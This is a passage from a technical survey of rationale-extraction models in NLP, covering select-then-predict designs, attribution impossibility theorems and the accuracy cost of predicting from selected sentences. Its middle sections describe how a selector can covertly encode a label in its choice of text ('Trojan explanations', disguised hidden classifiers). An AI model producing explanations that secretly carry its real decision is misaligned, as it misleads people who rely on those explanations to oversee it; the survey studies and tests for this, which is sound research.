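If two documents have the same rationale, the predictor receives the same input and returns the same label with the same probability. An editor could rewrite everything in the Crawford extract about her children and her withdrawal from public life, and the label would still be SUPPORTS as long as the selector still returned "Crawford married four times".

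The condition about the selector matters because the rest of the text can affect which rationale the selector picks, even though it can't affect the predictor once the rationale is fixed. A selector that processes the whole extract might pick a different sentence after the rewrite, and the label might then change. The proof therefore covers the predictor but not the selector.

The proof also does not establish which words in the sentence mattered or how the network combines them. *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) notes the second limitation.

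The proof also doesn't explain why the selector chose that sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate the problem with a long, mixed review of a book holder. The reviewer calls it nice, sturdy and a little too expensive. An imaginary model selects only the word "nice" and predicts that the review is positive. A user can't tell from the rationale whether sturdiness played a part, because the remark about sturdiness may have led the selector to pick "nice".

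Some relevant information will be missing from the rationale even if training works perfectly. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies inputs in which one feature determines which other features matter. One of its examples is a patient with chest pain. If the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, doctors should judge the risk from heart imaging. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the right scan and then pass on only the scan. The type of scan indicates which rule to apply, so the predictor doesn't need the troponin level, and the user never sees it, although it mattered for every patient. The paper proves that, when selector and predictor are trained together with a penalty for each selected feature, the best solution leaves out features like the troponin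 level.

### A hidden classifier behind the selector

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a model that satisfies the guarantee and still explains nothing. It labels reviews as positive or negative in three steps:

1. An ordinary classifier processes the whole review and computes a label.
2. The selector returns the first word of the review if this label is positive, and the first two words if it is negative.
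3. The predictor, which has learned to reproduce the classifier's label, receives only these words.

For "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", the predictor would receive "A horror" and output "negative" because the selection has two words. The guarantee holds because the predictor would receive no other text. But the full-text classifier would already have determined the label, and the selector would only pass it on through the word count. The model is as accurate as the hidden classifier and just as hard to understand.

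A user would soon notice that something was wrong with these rationales, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version. If the hidden classifier labels a review positive, the selector returns the three most positive words in the review, and if it labels the review negative, the three most negative. These rationales look sensible, but they depend on the hidden classifier just as much. A developer could also train a single network to imitate both the classifier and the selector, so that an inspector would find no separate classifier. Zheng and colleagues argue that a flexible selector could learn this arrangement in ordinary training, without anyone intending it.

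Jain and colleagues' method, FRESH, already has the same structure. Its snippets depend on a full-text classifier's attribution scores, although nobody designs them to signal a label.

A selector that picks one of ten sentences can convey up to log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits through its choice, which is more than the one bit needed to signal a label with two possible values. If it picks two of the ten, there are 45 possible pairs, and the choice can convey up to 5.5 bits. A selector that can keep or drop each word of a 145-word review can convey up to 145 bits. Restricting the selector to one whole sentence therefore removes most of its capacity, but leaves enough to signal the label.

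The predictor must also decode the signal. This is easy if the predictor receives the document with gaps where the other sentences were, because the position of the remaining sentence can stand for the label. If it receives only the sentence, the selector must choose one with a recognisable property, such as a comma for SUPPORTS and no comma for REFUTES. Suppose half of all sentences contain a comma, independently of one another. The chance that a ten-sentence document has no sentence of the required kind is then (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Each rationale would be an ordinary sentence, so a user would have little reason to suspect a code.

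Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more labels than features to select from, and that each selected feature adds to the training loss. Under these conditions, the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor selects at most one feature and encodes the label in that choice. Training may not find this solution, but when they trained an existing method, L2X, to recognise handwritten digits from one selected pixel per image, it reached 96% accuracy. One pixel can't show the shape of a digit, so the selector must have recognised the digit and encoded it in its choice of pixel.

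EVAL-X, a proposed check for signalling, trains a separate predictor on randomly selected parts of the input. Random selections contain no code, so this predictor can learn only what the content reveals about the label. If it does badly on the selector's rationales while the model's own predictor does well, the selector is probably signalling. A new predictor trained on the selector's rationales would be a poor check, because it could learn the code too.

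### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for a rationale that carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect. The position or number of selected words may encode the label, as in Zheng and colleagues' first construction. Arbitrary tokens may stand for labels, like the full stops and commas in Pruthi and colleagues' example. The selector may also pass on neutral text whenever it finds no sign of one label, so that the predictor learns to give the other label by default.

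Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether models leave such traces by training a separate network to predict a model's label from which word positions it had selected, without the words themselves. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing is 50% accurate, the network was 69% accurate for Lei and colleagues' model and 54% for FRESH. On the clinical-trial data, where guessing is 33.3% accurate, it was 33.5% and 38.9% accurate, respectively. They also tried to predict the label from the length of the text and counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On IMDB, these predictions were 51% accurate for the full reviews, 58% for the words that Lei and colleagues' model selected, and 52% for those that FRESH selected.

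Jacovi and Goldberg note that these results don't prove that the predictors used such signals. Some of the patterns may have a harmless explanation. For example, if critics tend to put their verdict at the end of a negative review, a selector that chooses passages only for their content will pick late passages more often from negative reviews. Still, the 69% shows that a real model's selection pattern contains a good deal of information about the label.

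A "dominant selector" can mislead users even when the predictor uses the selected words as users expect. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a favourable review that a model wrongly labels negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it has also learned from human rationales, and people avoid giving such a reason. It therefore passes "disappointed" to the predictor instead. The predictor bases its answer on that word, so the user sees an understandable mistake, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the prediction positive.

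A word that is weak evidence in general can become strong evidence through this kind of selection. Suppose that "disappointed" occurs in 60 negative and 40 positive reviews, some of which say that the writer was not disappointed. A review containing the word then has only a 60% chance of being negative. But if the selector passes the word on only after computing a negative label, the predictor can treat it as near-certain evidence. The rationale then appears to cause the label, although it is closer to a result of the label the selector had already computed.

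A selector that returns whole sentences can still compute the label from one sentence and return another that supports it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a select-then-predict design guarantees neither that the rationale is an unbiased summary of the text nor that it is evidence for a decision already made. They suggest that the rationale could be a true summary if the selector had no access to the task, but they knew of no model like this.

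Their alternative, predict-select-verify, reverses the order. The predictor first labels the full text. A selector then looks for a part of the text that gets the same label from the same predictor, and the program checks that it does. For the Crawford claim, a model would output SUPPORTS for the whole extract and then show a sentence for which it also outputs SUPPORTS. The selector can't influence the label through its choice of text, and the model loses no accuracy because it predicts from the full text.

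The drawback is that the rationale no longer shows all the text behind the prediction, only a part that would have been enough for the same label. With two labels, matching the label can be a weak test. If the model labels irrelevant sentences more or less at random, about half of them will pass.

Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many selections can pass the test, and they propose contrastive explanations to make the result more informative. In one example, a model labels a business article about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, the model labels the article correctly. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" changes the label to science and technology, so a developer knows which words to investigate.

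Zheng and colleagues disagree with this reversal. They want the selector to collect evidence without bias before the predictor weighs it, and they want people to be able to understand how the selector works. They also object that a text with words masked out is unlike the model's normal input, so the model's prediction from it may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg had tried to limit this problem by adding randomly masked texts to the training data. A whole sentence is also closer to normal input than a few scattered words. The objection about order is harder to answer, because predict-select-verify gives users no assurance that only the selected text influenced the label.

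### When the model scores each sentence separately

Every construction so far needs a selector that can use information from one part of the document and signal it by selecting another part. Glockner and colleagues' model has no such selector because it encodes each sentence separately. No part of the network processes the whole document, so no part can act as a hidden full-text classifier.

The model combines the sentences only by comparing their highest scores, so the effect of deleting a sentence can be worked out exactly. This is a deduction from the model's design, not a published result. In the earlier example with three candidates, the logits for SUPPORTS and REFUTES were 0.2 and 0.1 for the claim alone, 3.0 and 0.5 for sentence 1, and 0.4 and 1.0 for sentence 2.

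| Sentences left in the document | Winning candidate | Its highest logit | Label and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Sentence 1 | 3.0 | SUPPORTS, 92% |
| 1 only | Sentence 1 | 3.0 | SUPPORTS, 92% |
| 2 only | Sentence 2 | 1.0 | REFUTES, 65% |
| None | Claim alone | 0.2 | SUPPORTS, 52% |

Deleting sentence 2 changes nothing, because sentence 1 has the highest logit. Deleting sentence 1 leaves sentence 2 with the highest logit, which flips the label to REFUTES. A new sentence could change the outcome only if one of its logits were above 3.0.

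ERASER's sufficiency score is exactly zero because the model gives SUPPORTS the same probability with only the rationale and the claim as it does with the full document. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, where 0.35 is the probability of SUPPORTS from sentence 2. The candidates' scores also show when a document contains redundant evidence. If the second-highest candidate were another sentence about Crawford's four marriages, deleting the first would not change the label, and the user could see why.

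This design also partly explains why the model chose a sentence, since it always chooses the candidate with the highest logit. It doesn't explain how BERT computed a logit of 3.0 from the words in the sentence. The model may have learned a shortcut, for instance that sentences with numbers tend to support claims. But that shortcut would use only the sentence the user sees and would not encode information about text elsewhere.

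A weaker form of one of Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations is still possible. Suppose the model learns to give irrelevant sentences a REFUTES logit of about 1.0. When nothing in a document supports the claim, one of these sentences has the highest logit, and the user sees it as the rationale for REFUTES. The real reason for the prediction is that no sentence had a higher logit for SUPPORTS. An interface that shows only the top sentence would hide this, but a list of all the scores would show several irrelevant sentences with nearly equal values.

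### What the impossibility theorems show about attribution

Completeness, which means that the scores add up to the whole change in the output, is also a mathematical guarantee. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, stresses that such properties are theorems about the method and do not depend on a particular dataset or network. But users often want to know something else, such as whether changing a certain part of the input would change the prediction.

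Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that completeness can make this question harder to answer. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used implementation of the Shapley method, have both properties under mild conditions.

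Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when one input increases slightly. Take a model with a single input, whose value is 1, and a baseline of 0. Completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). Now compare two models:

- Between 0.9 and 1.1, model A's output equals the input u, so it rises. Below 0.9, a straight line connects it to an output of 1 at the baseline.
- Between 0.9 and 1.1, model B's output is 2 − u, so it falls. Below 0.9, a straight line again connects it to an output of 1 at the baseline.

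Suppose one model's output is rising at the input and another's is falling, but both models output 1 at the input and 1 at the baseline. Both get an attribution score of 0, so the user can't tell from the score which model is which, and would be wrong to conclude that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, they can construct a model that has both by adjusting what it does further away.

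They express the consequence as a limit on any test that uses only the scores. Let sensitivity be the test's worst-case chance of recognising a rising model, and specificity its worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "rising" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No test based on a complete and linear method can guarantee a better combination.

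The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions such as models A and B. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but a class containing only linear models doesn't.

The theorem concerns the worst case among all models in the class, so it doesn't show that scores are useless for a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. They prove that for curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, the score at a given point has the wrong sign in more than a quarter of cases. They also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none trained on text. SHAP and integrated gradients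 were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method was clearly better than guessing on the images.

The theorem may not apply to the question people usually ask about text, which is what would happen if a word or sentence were missing. The numbers in a word's vector can vary continuously, but an input that is either present or absent has only two values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend only to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

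Shapley scores for whole sentences can be similarly ambiguous. Suppose a full-text model gives SUPPORTS a probability of 1 if at least one of the two sentences about Crawford's marriages is present, and 0 otherwise. Each sentence gets a score of ½, because in half of the possible orders it is added first and raises the probability from 0 to 1. If another model gives a probability of 1 only when both sentences are present, just as a reader needs both for the question about lightning, each sentence again gets ½, because it is added last in half of the orders. A user who has only the scores can't tell whether deleting one sentence would have no effect, as in the first model, or reduce the probability from 1 to 0, as in the second.

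*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) extends the case against individual scores by showing that linear attribution can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. This gives some support to treating a sentence as one unit, although words that belong together are sometimes in different sentences. The two marriage sentences, for example, would be separate units, and their scores would have the ambiguity just described.

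The 2026 preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can meet three demands at once, including faithfulness and stability. A computer program has checked the proof, so an error in the derivation is unlikely, but the check doesn't establish how closely the definitions fit text models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the standard requirements for attribution methods tend to lead to similar scores, so switching to another method that meets them may not help much.

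The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues do not rule out several uses of attribution. If a model is linear, the scores reveal how it behaves. The main theorem also doesn't cover simple gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs) or LIME, because these methods are not both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients correctly identify whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, a task at which complete and linear methods can fail. This result is of limited use for text, because replacing "four" with "three" is a jump from one vector to another, and the gradient at "four" may not predict the result.

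They recommend choosing a precise question and running the model on many altered inputs. To find out whether any of ten pixels affects an image model, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would give a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features. A document of ten sentences has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of kept and deleted sentences, and a full-text model may need a separate run for each. Glockner and colleagues' model needs to score only 11 candidates, the ten sentences and the claim alone, because the label for any combination comes from the highest-scoring candidate that remains.

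## What it costs in accuracy to predict from selected sentences

A select-then-predict model guarantees that its explanation is faithful by discarding the text it doesn't select. Glockner and colleagues, who keep only the selected sentence, write that they "essentially buy faithfulness" this way. Discarding text makes the model less accurate than a full-text model, a comparable network that reads the whole document.

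Most studies measure accuracy with F1. For a single label such as REFUTES, precision P is the share of the model's REFUTES answers that are right, recall R is the share of false claims that it labels REFUTES, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 averages F1 over the labels, so a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. On FEVER, that strategy is right 49.6% of the time but gets a macro F1 of only 33.2 out of 100.

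Networks start training from random values, which affect their final scores. Three runs of full-text BERT on MultiRC scored 65.4, 67.9 and 68.6, so a gap of a point or two between models on this dataset may be noise.

### One sentence instead of the document

In 2020, Glockner and colleagues compared BERT-base predicting from the full text with their own model, which uses the same network but predicts from only one sentence. The table gives macro F1 on test data, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ±.

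| Dataset | Full text | One sentence, trained on labels only | One sentence, trained on labels and marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 ± 0.4 | 90.1 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 0.7 |
| MultiRC | 67.3 ± 1.3 | 65.2 ± 3.5 | 67.4 ± 0.4 |
| Movies | 90.1 ± 0.3 | 53.3 ± 14.1 | 85.6 ± 3.6 |

On FEVER, the restriction did not measurably reduce accuracy. This makes sense because one sentence settles almost every claim in the dataset, but the model still had to find that sentence without having seen any examples of good evidence. The BERT pipeline from ERASER also predicts from one sentence and does learn from marked evidence, yet it scored only 87.7, so keeping the loss of accuracy small depends on the design of the model as well as on the data.

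The MultiRC result is more surprising, because every question in that dataset needs at least two sentences. The three runs without marked evidence scored 69.4, 65.5 and 60.9, and the selections in the lowest-scoring run never matched the human evidence. Glockner and colleagues later retrained the model from a new starting point, and it reached 67.6. With that run in place of the failed one, the average would be 67.5, slightly above full-text BERT. The failed run therefore accounts for most of the 2.1-point gap in the table. A developer could probably have spotted that run from its low accuracy on held-out data.

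Full-text BERT is weak on MultiRC, and both it and the single-sentence model get many answers right through shortcuts such as word overlap. The loss in accuracy from reading only one sentence may be small because full-text BERT makes poor use of the others, so it doesn't show that single sentences contain the answers to the questions.

### Why one sentence fails on film reviews

On Movies, the model trained only on labels was 60.6% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. On the development data, it recognised 93% of the negative reviews but only 32% of the positive ones.

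Glockner and colleagues attribute the failure to how critics write. In one negative review, four sentences in a row praise the scenes between the two main characters, the acting and a subplot about one character's father. The next sentence says that the film "ultimately fails" because it is incoherent and its action scenes are overly familiar. A model that answers from any one of the first four sentences will call the review positive, because none of them indicates the final verdict. A person shown only that sentence would make the same mistake.

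The mixture of praise and complaints in a review also disrupts training, because the loss applies the review's overall label to both. The model's mistakes fit this account. For a favourable review of *Buffalo '66*, it selected a positive sentence and labelled it negative. For a favourable review of *Primary Colors*, it skipped clear praise, selected a sentence containing the word "scary" and again predicted "negative". Glockner and colleagues consider the small number of training reviews and their length to be lesser causes.

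Training with marked evidence raised the model's score from 53.3 to 85.6, still 4.5 points below full-text BERT. Many reviews evidently contain a sentence that gives the verdict, and the model can learn to find it from marked examples. It can't learn from the overall labels alone which sentences are verdicts and which are asides.

Models that select more text avoid the collapse but not all of the confusion. Paranjape and colleagues describe an error by Sparse IB, which keeps 40% of the sentences in a review. A critic who disliked *Babe: Pig in the City* began by praising the original *Babe* and noting that others had received the sequel enthusiastically. The model relied on those sentences and labelled the review positive.

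### Reading less or choosing badly

A selection can hurt accuracy because it is too short or because it contains the wrong sentences. An experiment by Paranjape and colleagues (2020) helps separate these causes. They trained BERT-base models on the full text, on Sparse IB's selections and on the sentences people had marked as evidence. The model trained on human-marked sentences also received them at test time.

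The scores are weighted F1, in which common labels count for more. Each is an average over five runs, published without a measure of spread. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and Evidence Inference is Lehman and colleagues' dataset of clinical trials.

| Dataset | Share of sentences Sparse IB keeps | Full text | Sparse IB, labels only | Sparse IB, a quarter of the evidence marked | Human-marked sentences |
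|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| Movies | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 71.7 |

Paranjape and colleagues probably swapped the human-marked scores for BoolQ and Evidence Inference in either the development or the test results. Their development scores are 71.65 for BoolQ and 85.39 for Evidence Inference, almost exactly the reverse of their test scores. In either order, both are well above the full-text scores.

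On all five datasets, a model did better with the human-marked sentences than with the whole text. Discarding most of a document can improve accuracy by removing distractions. On MultiRC, the predictor scored 9.8 points higher with the human-marked sentences than with the full text, and 4.7 points lower with the sentences Sparse IB selected. This 14.5-point difference comes largely from which sentences the predictor received.

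A comparison between studies supports this conclusion. On FEVER, Sparse IB keeps two sentences of a ten-sentence document and reaches an F1 of 84.7, while Glockner and colleagues' model keeps one and reaches 90.1. Both models use BERT-base and train without marked evidence. The two studies average F1 differently, but this hardly matters on FEVER because its two labels are about equally common. The model with less text was more accurate, so the amount of text can't explain Sparse IB's loss.

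Still, the human selections may exaggerate how much a better selector could gain. Annotators of film reviews marked passages that support the overall verdict. In a negative review with some praise, they would mark only the complaints, so the selection itself reveals the label. A selector could match it only by working out the verdict first. This may be why the model with human-marked sentences reached 97.0 on the Movies test data and a perfect score on the development data. MultiRC has less of this problem because its annotators marked evidence once per question, and the same sentences serve for right and wrong answers. Its gain of 9.8 points is therefore better evidence of the possible gain.

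Passages marked by humans aren't always enough for a prediction either. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) compared classifiers trained on full medical reports, on the marked passages alone, and on the reports with those passages removed. The classifiers trained on the marked passages did worst, far behind even those trained on the reports without them. The marks covered only about 4% of the text on average, and many were just a few words long. Experts mark such fragments knowing what the surrounding text says, which a classifier trained only on the fragments can't use.

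Length does matter when the selector is imperfect. In another of Paranjape and colleagues' experiments, a version of Sparse IB that kept 96% of FEVER's sentences scored 88.5 on the development data, while one that kept 14% scored 85.6. On Movies, the score fell from 91.0 with 98% of the sentences to 87.0 with 45%. A longer selection helps because it is more likely to include the right sentence, but it also gives the reader more text to search for the real reason.

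### What marked evidence adds

If poor sentence selection causes much of the accuracy loss, training the selector on examples of good selections should recover some of it. When trained with rationale sentences marked in a quarter of the training cases, Sparse IB gained 4.1 points on FEVER and 4.3 on MultiRC, which brought it within a point of the full-text model on both. Marking more cases added little. Even a quarter of FEVER's training data is more than 24,000 claims, so this approach still requires considerable annotation.

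The same treatment had much less effect on Sparse IB, which gained 1.4 points on Movies and 0.4 on Evidence Inference but lost 1.8 on BoolQ. Glockner and colleagues' model gained 32.3 points on Movies because marked evidence fixed a training method that had broken down on mixed reviews. Sparse IB did not have that problem.

A selector can also become much better at finding evidence without making predictions much more accurate. When Glockner and colleagues trained their selector with human-marked evidence on MultiRC, the share of its selected sentences that matched the marks rose from 34.6% to 74.3%, but macro F1 rose by only 2.2 points. The best run without marks scored 69.4, higher than the average of 67.4 for runs with marks.

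This seems to contradict the large gain from human-marked sentences in Paranjape and colleagues' experiment. The results probably differ because their model received all the marked sentences together, while Glockner and colleagues' model could use only one. When a question needs two sentences as evidence, one of them alone may be no more useful than a sentence that happens to share words with the answer.

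Allowing two sentences didn't solve the problem. Glockner and colleagues' two-sentence variant scored 66.7 ± 2.7 on MultiRC without marked evidence and 65.5 ± 3.6 with it. With marked evidence, it selected two sentences for about half of the questions. But BERT still encodes each sentence separately in this variant, and a predictor probably has to process two sentences together to benefit from selecting both well.

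Marked evidence is most useful when there are few labelled examples. Glockner and colleagues trained their models on random subsets of the data and found that marked evidence further improved performance on small subsets of FEVER. Without it, the single-sentence model tended to need more data to reach its best score. On MultiRC, full-text BERT and both versions of the single-sentence model improved similarly as the training set grew.

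### Excerpts cut with attribution scores

Jain and colleagues (2020) measured the loss in accuracy from FRESH, which uses attribution scores to cut each text to an excerpt and trains a new predictor on the excerpts. They used BERT and two variants, RoBERTa and SciBERT (which was trained on scientific papers). They tested three datasets with human rationales and two with very short texts. Of these two, SST contains single sentences to classify as positive or negative, and AGNews contains news items to classify by topic.

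The table gives average macro F1, rescaled to 0–100, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. For each method, it shows the variant with the highest average.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Share kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 20% | 90 (89–90) | 81 (80–82) | 74 (47–84) |
| AGNews | 30 | 20% | 94 (94–94) | 91 (90–91) | 92 (90–92) |
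| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 349 | 10% | 73 (73–78) | 68 (59–73) | 53 (45–56) |
| Movies | 728 | 30% | 95 (93–97) | 94 (92–95) | 87 (80–91) |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20% | 68 (68–69) | 67 (66–67) | 64 (61–65) |

FRESH lost one point on Movies and MultiRC, three on AGNews, five on the clinical abstracts and nine on SST. The excerpts differed in length much more than the percentages suggest. A fifth of an SST sentence is three or four tokens, while 30% of a film review is more than 200. Six tokens are usually enough to distinguish sport from business, but three words are often too few to tell what a critic thought, especially if the excerpt leaves out a "not".

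The Movies result shows that a predictor can handle mixed reviews when it receives a long excerpt. The best variant kept a single unbroken span of the review, so a selection can work without drawing words from all over the text. However, the comparison with Glockner and colleagues' 53.3 doesn't isolate the effect of length, because FRESH's first classifier processes the whole review and can find the passage that contains the verdict. Some of the predictor's accuracy may also come from a signal in the choice of text, although Jacovi and Goldberg found only a weak one in FRESH's selections.

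The scores in the table also slightly overstate how well the methods perform, because they are for the best of several variants, chosen after the test. Gradients scored higher than attention on MultiRC (67 against 63) but much lower on SST (70 against 81), so a developer with a new dataset would have to find out which to use. FRESH cuts out words or spans, so these results show that short excerpts can be enough for a prediction, but not how much accuracy a model would lose if it were restricted to whole sentences.

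### Documents too long for the model

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. BoolQ's articles average about 3,300 tokens and Evidence Inference's about 4,600, so even Paranjape and colleagues' "full-text" model received only one passage from each article, which a program chose because its words best matched the question. For Evidence Inference, only 51.8% of these passages contained any marked evidence.

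Selection can improve accuracy. The ERASER pipeline, which looks for evidence sentence by sentence, scored 70.8 on Evidence Inference, against 52.1 for the "full-text" model. Part of the gain may come from SciBERT, which the pipeline used instead of ordinary BERT. When Paranjape and colleagues ran the pipeline on BoolQ, it scored 62.3, slightly below the model with a single passage.

Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) took another approach to long documents in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*. They collected about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and trained models to predict, from the facts of a case, which articles of the human rights convention the applicants said the state had violated. There are 40 possible articles, and a case involves 1.8 of them on average. The facts are set out in numbered paragraphs, and only some help with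 the prediction. A paragraph describing a beating by police officers points to the article on torture, but one saying where the applicant was born is no use.

Their network is a small version of BERT trained on legal text. It encodes up to 50 paragraphs of 256 words one by one, then two further layers exchange information between the paragraphs. The model scores each paragraph from 0 to 1 and keeps those above 0.5. This cut-off would block the gradient, so training applies it when computing predictions but ignores it when computing the gradient.

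Four versions of the model have a penalty that steers them towards keeping 30% of the paragraphs, and three of these also have an addition meant to improve which paragraphs they keep. Another version has no length penalty and instead learns to select the paragraphs that the judges cited. The scores are micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all articles before computing F1, averaged over five runs.

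| Training method | Share kept | F1 from the kept paragraphs | F1 from the other paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 73.7 ± 0.6 | – |
| Length penalty only | 31.7% | 69.5 ± 2.4 | 58.8 ± 1.5 |
| Kept paragraphs must predict better than the rest | 31.4% | 68.1 ± 4.4 | 59.0 ± 1.5 |
| Kept paragraphs must differ from the rest | 31.4% | 69.8 ± 0.8 | 59.6 ± 2.7 |
| Kept paragraphs must predict better than a random selection | 31.5% | 70.5 ± 0.8 | 55.9 ± 2.8 |
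| Training on paragraphs that the judges cited | 33.1% | 69.2 ± 1.1 | 56.7 ± 6.6 |

Predicting from the selected text lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 5.6 points. The method with the smallest drop compares the model's selection with a random one during training and penalises the model unless its selection leads to better predictions. This method did better than training on the paragraphs that the judges cited in their decisions. Those citations are a poor substitute for evidence marked by an annotator. A lawyer who annotated 50 of the cases found that the citations missed relevant paragraphs and included others for technical reasons.

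The other paragraphs were still fairly informative, with scores of 55.9 or more against 30.8 for random answers. This suggests that the evidence in a case is spread over many paragraphs. But the model's layers exchange information between paragraphs before the selection, so a kept paragraph's vector may contain information from a discarded one, and vice versa. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that some information probably leaks this way. A model that removed the other paragraphs before encoding, as the guarantee requires, would probably lose more than 3.2 points.

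### Larger language models in 2026

The full-text models so far are small by current standards. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama-3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each with about eight billion parameters. They trained both to read the report an investigator writes at the scene and predict whether the death was an overdose.

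Experts had listed signs of an overdose, such as injection equipment or an earlier overdose. Gupta and colleagues used three large language models to label whether each sentence was evidence of each sign, and kept the majority label. They then trained a small medical version of BERT to predict these labels. The small model extracts every sentence it labels as evidence of at least one sign, and the larger model predicts from the extracted sentences. The table gives macro F1 on 927 test reports, rescaled to 0–100.

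| Predictor | Whole report | Selected sentences only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 77.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6 | 76.5 | 83.1 |

With the restriction, Llama lost 3.3 points and Qwen almost nothing, much the same range as BERT-base in 2020. The selector is also unusual because it was trained only to recognise the experts' signs, not to predict the outcomes it helps to predict. This is close to the selector without access to the task that Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for, and it leaves less reason to suspect that the choice of sentences encodes the answer.

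Both predictors did best when given the selected sentences together with the whole report. Repeating the important sentences evidently helps a model use them, even though it adds no new information. But this loses the guarantee that the answer depends only on the selected sentences, because the predictor can again use anything in the report. The same is true of language models that read the whole document and must support their answers with extracts. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), requiring extracts raised accuracy on Evidence Inference by 7.9 points for GPT-4 and 6.4 for Gemini 1.5, but made little difference on three of the five datasets.

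### Avoiding the cost by keeping the full text

In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) deliberately use a model that processes the full text. In one pass, it produces a label and, for every possible label, a mask that gives each word a value from 0 to 1. Neighbouring words influence one another's values, which favours longer passages over scattered words.

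To train the masks, the program builds two altered versions of the text for the correct label. If x is the list of word vectors, m the mask and b a neutral filler vector, the versions are

kept = m · x + (1 − m) · b

removed = (1 − m) · x + m · b

A word with a mask value of 0.9 is 90% itself and 10% filler in the first version, and the reverse in the second. The program feeds both versions back into the same model. It lowers the loss if the model still predicts the correct label from the kept words, and raises it if the probability of that label stays above a small threshold without them. The program uses these two extra passes only to evaluate the masks. The model doesn't learn to classify altered texts, so its accuracy on normal texts should not suffer. The gradient can pass through every step because the method uses no random sampling or hard cut-off.

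Brinner and Zarrieß compared this model with an ordinary classifier and several models that select words. They used BERT-base for film reviews and a medical version of BERT for INAS, a set of 954 titles and abstracts from research on invasive species. The INAS task is to recognise which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. The scores are F1, rescaled to 0–100.

| Model | Movies | INAS |
|---|---|---|
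| Ordinary classifier | 96.5 | 77.6 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß's model | 97.5 | 77.7 |
| Selector and predictor, after Lei and colleagues | 93.0 | 75.3 |
| The same with an opponent that predicts from the discarded words | 95.5 | 70.3 |
| A2R, which adds a predictor with a soft selection | 95.5 | 65.4 |
| A2R with added noise | 95.0 | 61.8 |

Their model matched the ordinary classifier on both datasets. They attribute its small lead to variation between training runs, which is reasonable because the Movies test set has only about 200 reviews, so one point is about two reviews. But this result doesn't show that models can now predict from selected text without losing accuracy, because this model classifies the full text. Its highlighted words are an explanation of the prediction, but they aren't the only text used to make it. In this respect the model is more like post-hoc attribution, and its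 explanations need the same tests of faithfulness.

In the other rows, the estimated loss from selection is 1.0 to 3.5 points on Movies and 2.3 to 15.8 on INAS. INAS has few training examples for ten labels, and some papers address several hypotheses. A selector that makes one selection for all the labels has to include evidence for each of them. The range is wide enough that the choice of training method again matters at least as much as the restriction to selected sentences.

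### The cost for different kinds of task

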